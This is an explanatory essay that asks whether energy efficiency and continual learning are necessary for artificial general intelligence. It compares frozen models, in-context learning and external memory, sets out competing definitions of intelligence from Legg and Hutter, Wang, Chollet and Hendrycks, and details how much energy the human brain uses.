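# Are energy efficiency and continual learning necessary for artificial general intelligence?

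## What does the argument claim, and what would make a condition necessary?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial system that can do the range of cognitive work people can do. Definitions vary, but researchers disagree more about how to build AGI. One dispute is whether it needs the energy efficiency and continual learning of the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts by the usual estimate and keeps learning throughout life. Developers train a large AI model in a data centre that draws megawatts, then fix its parameters and release it. Some researchers conclude that energy efficiency and continual learning are necessary for general intelligence, and that making today's models larger cannot achieve either.

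In July 2026 Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning (in which an AI system learns by acting and receiving rewards), left John Carmack's start-up Keen Technologies to set up Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026), the lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. Sutton doubts that scaling up language models leads to real intelligence. Many people share this doubt, though not all for his reasons, and several of them mean something weaker than "necessary" when they cite the brain as a model.

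### What changes in a frozen model, and what stays the same

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a neural network, which is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each part influences the next. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer has the network predict each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text and shifts the weights slightly towards values that would have predicted better. In shorter stages that follow, the developer adjusts the weights again so that the model gives useful answers. Running the trained model is called inference, and it ordinarily doesn't change the weights. A model whose weights stay fixed while people use it is called a frozen model.

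A frozen model can still appear to remember things. Suppose a user called Ines tells a chatbot her name, and ten minutes later it addresses her as Ines. The software feeds the whole conversation back into the model for each reply, so her name is part of the input. If she also pastes in twenty of her old expense claims and the model then fills in the next one her way, that is in-context learning: improving at a task by using material in the current input. The next day she opens a new conversation, and the chatbot still greets her by name because the software saved a line about her to a database and copied it into the new input. The database is external memory, and if the line were deleted, the chatbot could not greet her by name in later conversations. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Anthropic's chatbot Claude works this way, and compares it to the man in the film *Memento*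 who cannot form memories and tattoos notes on his skin. Neither in-context learning nor external memory changes the model's weights.

In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Javed and Sutton, Javed says that extra context changes a model's state but not its weights. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, goes further and calls the "learning" in in-context learning a misnomer, arguing that learning ordinarily means a permanent update of the system.

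Developers choose whether to freeze a model's weights. Javed himself cites the Tab autocomplete model from the coding company Cursor, which updates the model's weights with batches of data from many users. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that diagnosed its own failures and edited the weights behind them, without further training. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 points on 490 problems it had never seen. In one such failure, the unedited model had repeated a single sentence 549 times until it hit the length limit. Repairing a fault in one conversation falls short of lifelong learning, but it means that "large models are frozen" describes how companies release them and leaves open what they could become.

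### The argument in premises

Different authors hold different parts of the argument. Joined together, it runs like this:

1. Human brains are the only general intelligences anyone knows of.
2. Brains are frugal with energy, and they learn continuously.
3. Both traits are essential to general intelligence and not incidental to it.
4. Large frozen models have neither trait.
5. Added scale, meaning more parameters, data and computing power, does not create them.

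Therefore scale alone will not turn frozen models into AGI, and anything that is AGI will be both frugal and a continual learner.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that these traits are essential. Someone could admire brains, believe that present models use too much energy and don't keep learning, doubt that any amount of scale will change either fact, and still expect an AGI with both limitations. The conclusion also combines two conditions, and one may well be necessary without the other, since a good reason to require continual learning need not be a reason to require energy efficiency. The premise about scale also rules out less than it seems to. If engineers can add a learning mechanism to a very large model, the combination might do what scale alone could not.

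The description of brains is the least disputed part of the argument. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) write in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that biological brains learn throughout life and reason flexibly on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems. They look for principles that engineers could borrow, which makes sense whether or not energy efficiency and continual learning are necessary for general intelligence.

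Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, comes closer to making the whole argument. He writes that evolution optimised biological intelligence "for exactly the traits current AI lacks: energy efficiency and continuous learning", and he expects a brain-like design to reach general intelligence for less money than scaling would. Yet he calls biological plausibility "an engineering strategy" and allows that a future synthetic intelligence may diverge from biology, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these traits are strictly necessary.

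Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2025) state the premise about scale most plainly in *Personalized Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) via Neuroscience-Inspired Continuous Learning Systems*, where they argue that AGI requires new architectures "rather than merely scaling up existing models". They want a system that learns on a phone or inside a humanoid robot, and much of their case for efficiency comes from that choice of device. Chatterjee, Jha and Parhi (2025) also think size has not solved the problem. They put the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at tenfold, from 175 billion parameters to 1.76 trillion, and say that models remain brittle when conditions differ from the training data.

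In *LIFE*, Lee and Hosangadi (2026) of Nokia Bell Labs call energy efficiency and continual learning "closely coupled", because a model that can learn incrementally needs less expensive retraining. They aim to build software that runs data centres, and describe their ambitions as humbler than superintelligence. They accept external memory as a way to achieve continual learning, but Sutton and Javed would not accept it as enough.

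Sutton and Javed insist on continual learning but treat running on 20 watts as a target. "All learning is continual", Sutton says, and he finds it odd that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from a system whose weights never change. Javed does not object to pretraining itself, only to stopping learning afterwards. Their reason is the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must keep revising its approximations. Javed says a trillion-parameter agent running on 20 watts is impossible with current technology, since merely holding the parameters in memory would probably use more power, but he hopes for it in five to ten years. In the abstract of his talk *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton does not include low power among the things the field needs to get back on track to true intelligence, which he lists as agents that learn continually,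 world models and planning, high-level knowledge that a system can learn, and a learned ability to generalise.

So the person who argues hardest for one condition does not assert the other. Some experts on scaling also reject the argument's conclusion altogether. For example, the publication Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI as expecting continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

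### Why the example of the brain is not enough

A condition is necessary for AGI if nothing that lacks it could be AGI. It is sufficient if anything that has it would be AGI, and merely useful if it makes AGI cheaper, better or easier to reach. Energy efficiency and continual learning together are not sufficient. A squirrel learns all its life on far less power than a person uses, but it cannot do the range of work that people do.

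Showing that a condition is useful is much easier than showing that it is necessary, and people often mistake evidence of usefulness for evidence of necessity. If models that update their weights beat frozen ones by ten points on some test, updating is useful on that test. Updating is necessary for general intelligence only if no frozen model can achieve general intelligence, so a single frozen model that did would show that updating isn't necessary.

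The brain's example alone does not show that energy efficiency and continual learning are necessary for general intelligence. Every known general intelligence has a blood supply, consists of cells, sleeps, and began as an infant. On the face of it, the evidence that general intelligence needs blood is as good as the evidence that it needs low power, because all known cases have both. People dismiss the inference about blood because they know what blood does for a brain and can see that something else might deliver energy and remove waste heat just as well. Judging whether energy efficiency and continual learning are necessary likewise requires asking what each one does and whether something else could do it.

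The brain's energy efficiency has another possible explanation. Animals have to find their food, so evolution would favour brains that use little energy whether or not intelligence required it. Squirrels have energy-efficient brains too, which suggests that the trait goes with being an animal more than with being generally intelligent. A machine connected to a power grid is not under the same pressure to save energy.

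A better candidate reason for requiring continual learning is that skills can stop working when conditions change. Javed describes people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, and over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. A failure to adapt may have held back AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. Some leading players conjectured that its win rate levelled off because the same few opponents kept meeting it and worked out how to beat it, while it did not change. This is only a conjecture about a game, but the argument needs a reason of this kind, which explains what goes wrong without continual learning.

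### Necessary by definition, by physics, or in practice

Even with a reason supplied, "necessary" can mean things of very different strength.

Some conditions are necessary by definition, as three sides are for a triangle. Erden makes a claim of this kind when he says that integrating new knowledge with old "could be considered as necessary in the very definition of learning itself", and so does Sutton when he says that all learning is continual. Overmann includes continual learning in his definition of intelligence, which he would measure by how fast a system acquires new skills. No experiment can overturn a necessity of this kind, but it does not show that a machine without the trait could do less. Overmann accepts that combinations of present approaches may one day pass benchmarks that treat AGI as a black box and test only what it can do. Such a machine would be AGI by the black-box definition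 but would fall short of true general intelligence by his.

Physics can also impose conditions. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that any machine that erases a bit of information at temperature T must use at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on this scale as conceptual yardsticks far beyond the reach of current hardware. But Landauer's bound doesn't support the argument, because it sets only the minimum energy a computation could use. Energy efficiency would be necessary only if some law prevented a machine that wasted energy from being intelligent, and it is hard to think what that law would be.

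The remaining kind is necessity in practice, where cost or engineering rules an option out. It varies with prices, time and place. A commenter in the online discussion *The comparison should between GPT-3 and linguistic-cortex* estimated the electricity cost of an AGI that drew a thousand times the brain's 20 watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 20 kilowatts would cost $2 an hour, perhaps a little more with cooling, which was less than the commenter's local minimum wage. At that price, the electricity use would matter little to an employer. But a walking robot with a two-kilowatt-hour battery could run the same machine for only six minutes.

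Some claims that sound like physics are also about practical limits. The forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, from November 2025, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up the reinforcement learning of language models by as much again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. The post calls this physically impossible, but the figure depends on the present supply of electricity and the present efficiency of one training method, and both can change. A practical barrier of that size could still stop a project for as long as it lasted.

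### Energy efficiency and sample efficiency

The same post shows how easily data efficiency and energy efficiency can be confused. Its thesis is that general intelligence requires learning quickly from very little new data. Its main example is AlphaStar, which first imitated human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years of StarCraft II against itself. The post gives human professionals a deliberately generous 23 years of practice, which means they learn more than 2,500 times faster. Some paragraphs later, the post presents electricity as the obstacle instead.

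The first of these quantities is sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. Energy efficiency is the useful work a system does per joule. (Both differ from power, the energy used per second. Setting a brain's 20 watts beside a data centre's megawatts compares power, and says little about efficiency until one knows how much work each is doing.) A simple identity connects them:

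energy to learn a skill = number of experiences × energy spent per experience

A learner that needs 2,500 times fewer experiences will use 2,500 times less energy only if each experience takes the same amount of energy, which often isn't the case. A system that analysed every game for hours might need a hundredth of the games but spend a thousand times the energy on each, making it a hundred times more sample-efficient while using ten times as much energy overall. Another commenter in the GPT-3 discussion suspects that the brain makes a similar trade, giving up some computational efficiency to learn from less data.

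Several authors treat data efficiency and computational cost separately. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) lists them as separate entries in a section on why AGI is unlikely to come from scaling language models alone. *Brain Efficiency*, a long online analysis, also gives learning efficiency, measured in samples or bits, its own category. Lee and Hosangadi instead use "learning efficiency" to mean gaining new knowledge with minimal data, computation and energy. That is a reasonable design goal, but combining the three makes it difficult to tell which of them a system would fail without.

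Sample efficiency is also distinct from continual learning, though critics of frozen models often want both. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Waymo's driving system keeps learning from experience and has covered more than 200 million miles. A teenager in Florida can qualify for a licence after 50 supervised hours, so Waymo's system learns continually but very slowly by comparison. When the commenter who worked out the $2 an hour asked why anyone would treat energy as essential, the reply was that the brain needs little energy or data to train. The commenter then wondered whether data efficiency was the real point. For many versions of the argument it probably is, and they could leave out the 20 watts without weakening the case.

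## Do definitions of general intelligence already require learning or economy?

If the definition of general intelligence included continual learning or energy efficiency, no evidence from brains would be needed to show that AGI requires them, but definitions vary. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gathers more than 70 definitions that differ widely on both points. Roger Schank's is "Intelligence means getting better over time", which would exclude a system that never improved, however able it was. Ray Kurzweil's is the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, in achieving goals, which requires economy but not learning. Another, doing well at a broad range of tasks, requires neither.

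The same two tests apply to the definitions of AGI that researchers have since proposed. The first is whether a system that never learned anything could satisfy the definition. The second is whether two systems that behave identically could get different verdicts because one uses more resources.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reduce their collection to one informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turn it into a formula:

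Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. Here π is the agent, which they treat as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far (observations, rewards and the agent's own actions) and gives the next action. An environment μ is a game, a maze or anything else that answers each action with a new observation and a reward. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousand times less than one that takes 10. The weighted total, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

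The formula has no term for learning, but an agent cannot score well without it. Suppose that in one environment only "left" earns a reward, that in another, equally simple, only "right" does, and that the available reward is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. An agent that always goes left earns 1 in the first environment and nothing in the second. An agent that starts with left and switches as soon as no reward arrives earns 1 and 1/2. If it needs two failures before it switches, it earns 1 and 1/4. So the sum is higher for agents that learn, and higher still for those that learn faster. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score for the same reason. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

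The agent can learn this way while following the same rule π for its whole life. Its behaviour adapts because the history that π takes as input keeps growing.

The resources an agent uses do not affect its score. The agent and the environment take turns, so the environment waits however long the agent computes, and two agents that make the same moves get the same score even if one uses far more energy. AIXI, an agent Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible score, and it never stops learning and uses unlimited computation. It considers every environment that could have produced its history, weights each by its simplicity, looks ahead through all possible futures and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Hutter proved that it converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate K for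 every environment, and the rest of the calculation would be infeasible even if K were known.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource limits out of their definition of intelligence, calling such limits "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real machine has limited resources, requiring limits excludes nothing. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. People also don't usually judge intelligence by the resources it uses. A rat with human abilities, they argue, would not count as more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. They regard intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal for AI research, but not as part of the definition of intelligence.

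Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects that Legg and Hutter's score depends on which imaginary computer one uses to measure complexity, and that a suitable choice can make any software agent optimal. They concede that the choice can change the ranking, but expect little effect among highly capable agents. Bennett instead treats software, hardware and surroundings as one system, and his definition of adaptability includes how fast a system adapts and how much energy it needs to do so. He counts a system as AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. He gives no numerical limit on energy use, so an artificial scientist that wastes energy would seem to qualify.

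### Wang's definition and what it means by resources

Pei Wang of Temple University argues in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that intelligence is a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while operating with "insufficient knowledge and resources", the kind of condition that Legg and Hutter reject. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) rates Wang's definition among those closest to winning a consensus.

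Wang's condition has three parts. The system is finite, so its speed and memory are roughly constant. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and an answer loses value with delay. It is also open, so its tasks and information can concern anything, and new information can contradict its existing beliefs. The system must adapt within its own lifetime and from its own experience, so evolution over generations does not count. It can be intelligent even when its attempts to adapt turn out badly. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, recommends giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people speak of animals and human experts.

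Wang's definition therefore makes learning necessary. In his terms, a program that already has an adequate procedure for every problem it meets is only computing. In *A General Theory of Intelligence* he accepts the consequence that a problem stops needing intelligence once somebody has solved it and a computer can run the solution.

Wang's definition also requires economy, but only in the sense that a system must manage its own limited resources, mainly processing time and memory, when they fall short of what its tasks demand. A system can meet this requirement while consuming enormous amounts of energy. A 100-megawatt data centre would qualify as long as people asked more of it than it could do in the time available, while a 20-watt device that only ever met easy problems would not.

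A more recent definition, in *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), mentions energy explicitly. It treats intelligence as a "resource-bounded capacity" to acquire, compress and use structure that improves prediction and control, always within finite energy, time and memory. Every physical machine has finite energy, so this requirement excludes AIXI but no machine that anyone could build. This is the sense in which Legg and Hutter call such a requirement superfluous.

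Wang answers that charge by arguing that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, whichever kind is called "intelligent", and that the limited kind need not turn into the other as its resources grow. Researchers who design a machine by starting with an ideal like AIXI and scaling it down may therefore end up with the wrong one. This could well be right, but it gives no reason to prefer 20 watts to 20 megawatts, since both are limited.

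Wang's definition doesn't mention weights either. He does criticize machine-learning research for usually treating learning as a procedure that produces a finished model, which he considers a restricted version of what people do. That criticism closely fits frozen models. It is less clear whether a frozen model with external memory would satisfy him, because he expects new experience to become part of the system's beliefs, and it is debatable whether a saved note is a belief.

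### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzles, separates intelligence from skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Schematically, a system's score on each task is the expected value of

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over a range of tasks, weighted by how much each one matters. Skill is the level of performance the system reaches. Generalisation difficulty lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the solution goes beyond what the system started with and what the training examples required. Priors are the relevant knowledge built into the system, and experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task that is equally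 difficult for both, and each starts with a tenth of the solution. If one needs another tenth from experience and the other needs seven tenths, they divide by 0.2 and 0.8, so the first scores four times as high.

Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a system that can already do a task from the start scores very low, because it has hardly any generalising left to do. He concludes that "Intelligence must involve learning and adaptation". However, his definition does not require continual learning. To keep the mathematics simple, he resets the system to a blank state before each new task, and he mentions lifelong learning only as a possible extension.

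Chollet's definition also doesn't require the learning to happen in a neural network's weights. One of his examples of an intelligent system is a program that looks at a puzzle and writes a second program to solve it. The second program is frozen, and has skill but no intelligence. A frozen language model might resemble either program. It is like the second when it reproduces what it learned in training, but when it learns an unfamiliar task in context, it seems to generate a new skill, which is what Chollet wants to measure.

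The formula does not include energy. Chollet lists it with computation, time and risk among the factors that other researchers might add, and thinks it matters most for biological systems. He says information efficiency is often a proxy for energy efficiency, though the two can differ.

Cost became a consideration later, through the ARC benchmark. In each ARC puzzle, the solver has to work out the rule that transforms one small grid into another. ARC Prize, which runs the contests, publishes the cost per task alongside accuracy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the private puzzles in the benchmark's second version at $0.20 per task, while untrained members of the public could between them solve every task in that version. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which covers a newer version with interactive environments, plots cost against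 performance and states that true intelligence includes solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

That goes further than Chollet's formula. Dollar cost is also an imprecise measure of energy use, since a cloud provider that halved its prices would make every entry look twice as economical without saving any electricity. A cost figure helps rank two systems that solve the same puzzles, but it doesn't set a maximum cost for a system to count as intelligent.

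### Lists of human abilities

Other definitions start from what people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of test results. Ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and visual processing, count for 10% each, and a score of 100% signifies AGI.

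"A Definition of AGI" lists ten cognitive abilities, including long-term memory storage, which it describes as the capability to continually learn new information. An evaluator might ask the system to name a person it met the day before, or check whether it formats a balance sheet to a standard mentioned earlier in the week. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored 0% on storage. AGI requires a score of 100%, so continual learning is necessary by this definition. The list includes speed but not energy efficiency.

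Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% without being able to store new memories, and would then suffer from a form of "amnesia". Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that anyone could call such a system generally intelligent, and blames the equal weights given to each ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same data with geometric means, which multiply scores instead of adding them. A zero anywhere then brings the result close to zero, so high scores elsewhere cannot make up for an inability to store anything new. For example, on retrieving long-term memories, GPT-5 scored 67 out of 100 for fluency and 0 for avoiding made-up answers, which gives a weighted average of 40 but a weighted geometric mean of 0.3.

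Hendrycks and colleagues seem to want the learning to happen inside the model. They suggest that an add-on module that keeps adjusting the weights might provide the storage. They call using very long inputs in place of memory a "capability contortion", meaning that one strength covers for a weakness, and they say the same of searching outside documents. They object to long inputs on practical grounds, because these take a lot of computation, overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated material. They add that document search is no substitute for integrated memory. Yet their tests check only behaviour, so a frozen model with well-kept notes would seem to pass them if it could name yesterday's visitor and apply this week's standard, month after month.

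Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, regards learning as almost a defining feature of AGI. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, start from the view that intelligence is the "ability to adapt to change" and argue that a model with frozen weights cannot keep up with fundamental shifts in its data or its users' needs. Even so, they favor using in-context learning for fast adaptation and updating the weights only occasionally.

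Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, proposes a stage between narrow and general AI. A system reaches it to the extent that it performs competitively on diverse tasks without hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that people choose by hand. This definition doesn't require continual learning, since a system could choose all its own settings, finish training and never learn again. Kriuk reserves "general" for systems that also form their own goals.

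The main definitions compare as follows.

| Definition | Does it require learning? | Does it count resources? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | In effect, since an agent must use its history to score well | No, though it rewards learning from little data |
| Wang | Yes, within the system's lifetime | Time and memory must be scarce |
| Chollet | Yes, but nothing has to carry over between tasks | Only information; energy is an optional extra |
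| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, and it must last between sessions | Only time, as speed |
| Bennett | Yes, as generally as a human scientist | Data and energy, with no limit on either |

All of these definitions require learning of some kind, though only Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly test whether what a system learns lasts from one session to the next. None requires the system's weights to change or limits its energy use.

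### Does the name matter?

If a system did all human cognitive work while its weights stayed fixed, a definition of AGI that requires weight updates would exclude it. Such a system would keep accounts, write software, run experiments and pick up a new employer's habits as a person would, storing what it learns in files. It is hard to see what excluding it would achieve, since employers would still want it and the people it replaced would still need other jobs.

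Legg and Hutter took this attitude when they answered the philosopher Ned Block, who had imagined a machine that conversed by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. They did not care whether an agent was clever and efficient or "absurdly inefficient", so long as it could solve a huge range of problems. The same reasoning applies to how much electricity an agent uses.

However, calling a system AGI can move company valuations, trigger regulation and change what contracts require. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. He checked it against five families of definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the performance-based family. It did not hold under three others, and it could not be settled under the economic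 family without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so other judges might differ on details, but the paper is right that whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition.

People have attached these consequences to the term "AGI". OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. A contract that used that threshold would take effect whether or not the system kept learning, so the label's legal importance doesn't support making continual learning or energy efficiency a requirement for AGI.

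Wang gives a better reason to care about working definitions, which is that they set the goals of research. Researchers who aim at Hendrycks's list will work on memory, which they might never think about if they wanted a machine that wins at fixed tasks. A laboratory could therefore sensibly adopt a learning-based definition as a useful target, but other laboratories might reach the same abilities with a different one.

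The most serious reply questions the thought experiment on the grounds that human cognitive work includes learning to do things nobody has done before. A system that had mastered every existing job at release but could learn nothing afterwards would be a large collection of skills in Chollet's sense. It might fail in the first week after the tax code changed. Calling it AGI would then mislead buyers about what it could do the following year.

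But this reply relies on a prediction that the frozen system will fall behind. Someone who thinks files and long inputs are enough will predict that it keeps up. The two would still disagree if they stopped using the term AGI, which is a good sign that the dispute about learning is more than verbal. This is harder to show for the dispute about energy. If two people agree on everything a system can do and how much electricity it uses, they can only disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

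## How much energy do brains and AI systems use?

People who argue from the brain usually compare a figure for its energy use with one for AI. The neurologist Yongjun Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, contrasts the "mere 20 W" that supports human perception, memory, learning and thought with the enormous computing resources and energy that AI often needs. Both descriptions are roughly right, but they cover different things over different periods, and writers rarely say which parts of the person or the data centre they have counted.

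The calculations are easiest to follow in watt-hours. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A kilowatt-hour is a thousand watt-hours, a megawatt-hour is a million, and a gigawatt-hour is a billion.

### Where the three-watt figure comes from

Published figures for the human brain's power use range from 3 to 23 watts, and the usual figure is 20. *Power of a Human Brain*, Hypertextbook's collection of estimates, includes the simplest calculation that comes close to it. Someone who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day uses an average of 116 watts, and the brain uses about a fifth of that, or 23 watts. Starting from a rounder 100 watts for the body gives 20.

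Measurements of the adult brain's power use agree fairly well, at about 17 to 20 watts. Faria-Pereira and Morais (2022) report in *Synapses* that an adult brain takes up 49 millilitres of oxygen a minute, out of 250 for the whole body at rest. Burning glucose, the sugar that supplies almost all the brain's energy, releases about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so the brain uses about 17 watts. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, uses a median estimate for young adults of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute, which would provide about 20 watts if the brain burned all of it. The two results differ partly because the brain uses some of its glucose without oxygen. Faria-Pereira and Morais put that share at 8 to 15%, and subtracting it from 20 watts leaves 17 or 18.

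The 3-watt figure comes from *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021), which estimates that the grey matter of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses about 3 watts. Grey matter contains the cell bodies of neurons and most of the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. The estimate excludes the rest of the brain, including the cerebellum, the brainstem and the white matter, which consists of long insulated fibres between regions. It also excludes the heat that cells give off when they turn glucose into ATP, the molecule they use as fuel. The 20-watt figure includes both, because it measures the energy in the glucose that the whole brain uses.

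Lennie's numbers allow a rough check of Levy and Calvert's figure of 3 watts for the cortex. He attributes 44% of the brain's glucose use to the neocortex, which comes to 8.8 watts, and assumes that each molecule of glucose yields 30 molecules of ATP. If a mole of ATP delivers about 50 kilojoules inside a cell, a common textbook value, then slightly more than half of the glucose's energy reaches ATP, and the cortex has nearly 5 watts available. That is more than 50% higher than Levy and Calvert's figure, so 3 watts is not a precise number even for the cortex.

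The figure of 3 watts sometimes given for the brain's power leaves out the white matter that connects regions of the cortex, the brainstem that keeps the body breathing, and the chemistry that makes ATP. The cortex depends on all of these, and they all use energy. Quoting 3 watts for a brain is like quoting, for a data centre, only the power that reaches the arithmetic units on its chips. Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo's *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026) nevertheless takes 3 watts as the power the human brain uses "for computing and communication", and uses it to argue that the brain runs close to a physical limit.

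Levy and Calvert were mainly interested in what the cortex uses its ATP for. They treat each neuron as estimating something from the signals it receives, then sending the result on. Computation covers the energy used to pump ions back after the incoming currents that lead up to each output pulse. Communication covers the energy used to keep the long output fibres charged, send pulses along them and recycle the packets of chemical that carry the signal across each synapse. For example, a cell in the visual cortex computes when it responds to a horizontal bar, while the optic nerve only communicates because it carries signals from the eye towards the brain without changing them.

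*Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, the preprint of the audit, reports that computation takes about 0.1 watts and long-distance communication about 3.5 watts. Their 3.6-watt total exceeds the 3 watts for the grey matter, even without upkeep. The most likely explanation is that the totals cover different tissue. Long-distance fibres run through white matter, which the 3-watt figure excludes and the 3.5-watt figure would have to include.

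The 0.1-watt figure for computation is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. An earlier version of the same work, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at a little over 20 times as much. A revision a year later halved the computation figure. Other estimates divide the energy differently. Lennie attributed only 13% of cortical energy to restoring the ions that pulses move, and about half to work unrelated to signalling. A later budget, cited by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, gives 70% of grey matter's energy to signalling, with 49% for transmission across synapses alone. Much depends on how often neurons fire. Lennie calculated that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 pulses per neuron per second, while the early budget for rat cortex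 assumed 4. The brain's total power is known to within a few watts, but the amount used for computing depends heavily on how computing is defined.

### What effort and learning add

Levy and Calvert estimate that 27% of the cortex's power goes to building synapses, which means growing the structure, making new membrane and moving materials to where the cell needs them. Of the cortex's 3 watts, that is about 0.8 watts, or eight times the 0.1 watts they attribute to computation. The figure for building synapses matters more to the argument about general intelligence than the one for computation. Some of this power probably goes to replacing worn parts and stores nothing new, so 0.8 watts is better read as an upper limit on what the adult cortex uses to change itself.

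Concentrating, by contrast, takes little extra energy. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) reviewed brain-imaging studies in *The metabolic costs of cognition* and found that goal-directed tasks raise the brain's glucose use by about 5% over rest. Using their figure of 17 watts for the whole brain, hard thought adds about 0.85 watts. Energy use changes more in active regions. Faria-Pereira and Morais report that visual stimulation raises ATP production in the visual cortex by 12 to 17%, and Lennie cites a rise of about 50% in its glucose use between darkness and a bright flicker. Jamadar and colleagues note that energy use falls at the same time in regions that are busier at rest.

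A resting brain therefore still has work to do. It keeps the body's temperature, blood sugar and heartbeat in range, and it consolidates memories. In Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, the neuroscientist Jordan Theriault suspects that most of the brain's baseline energy use goes into predicting what will happen next. Jamadar and colleagues add that constant background activity keeps neurons close to firing, so the brain can start a task quickly with little extra energy.

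The energy used in an hour of hard thinking can reasonably be counted as either the extra 0.85 watt-hours that the effort requires or the roughly 18 watt-hours that the brain uses in total. Quanta points out that over 20 days of unbroken effort, the brain would use an extra day's worth of energy, which could have mattered a great deal to people who were short of food.

The energy the brain uses for learning is harder to separate from the energy it uses for everything else, but childhood gives some idea of its scale. Jamadar and colleagues report that in early childhood, when synapses are growing and changing fastest, the brain uses up to half of the body's basal energy. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) reports that the number of synapses rises and falls as a brain matures, while the energy each one uses stays almost the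 same for a given species and region. In the primate cortex, a synapse uses 5,000 to 9,000 molecules of glucose a second. Much of a young brain's energy therefore goes to running a large number of synapses, many of which it will later remove. The same study found signs that growth of the cortex needs additional energy, some of it diverted from the synapses.

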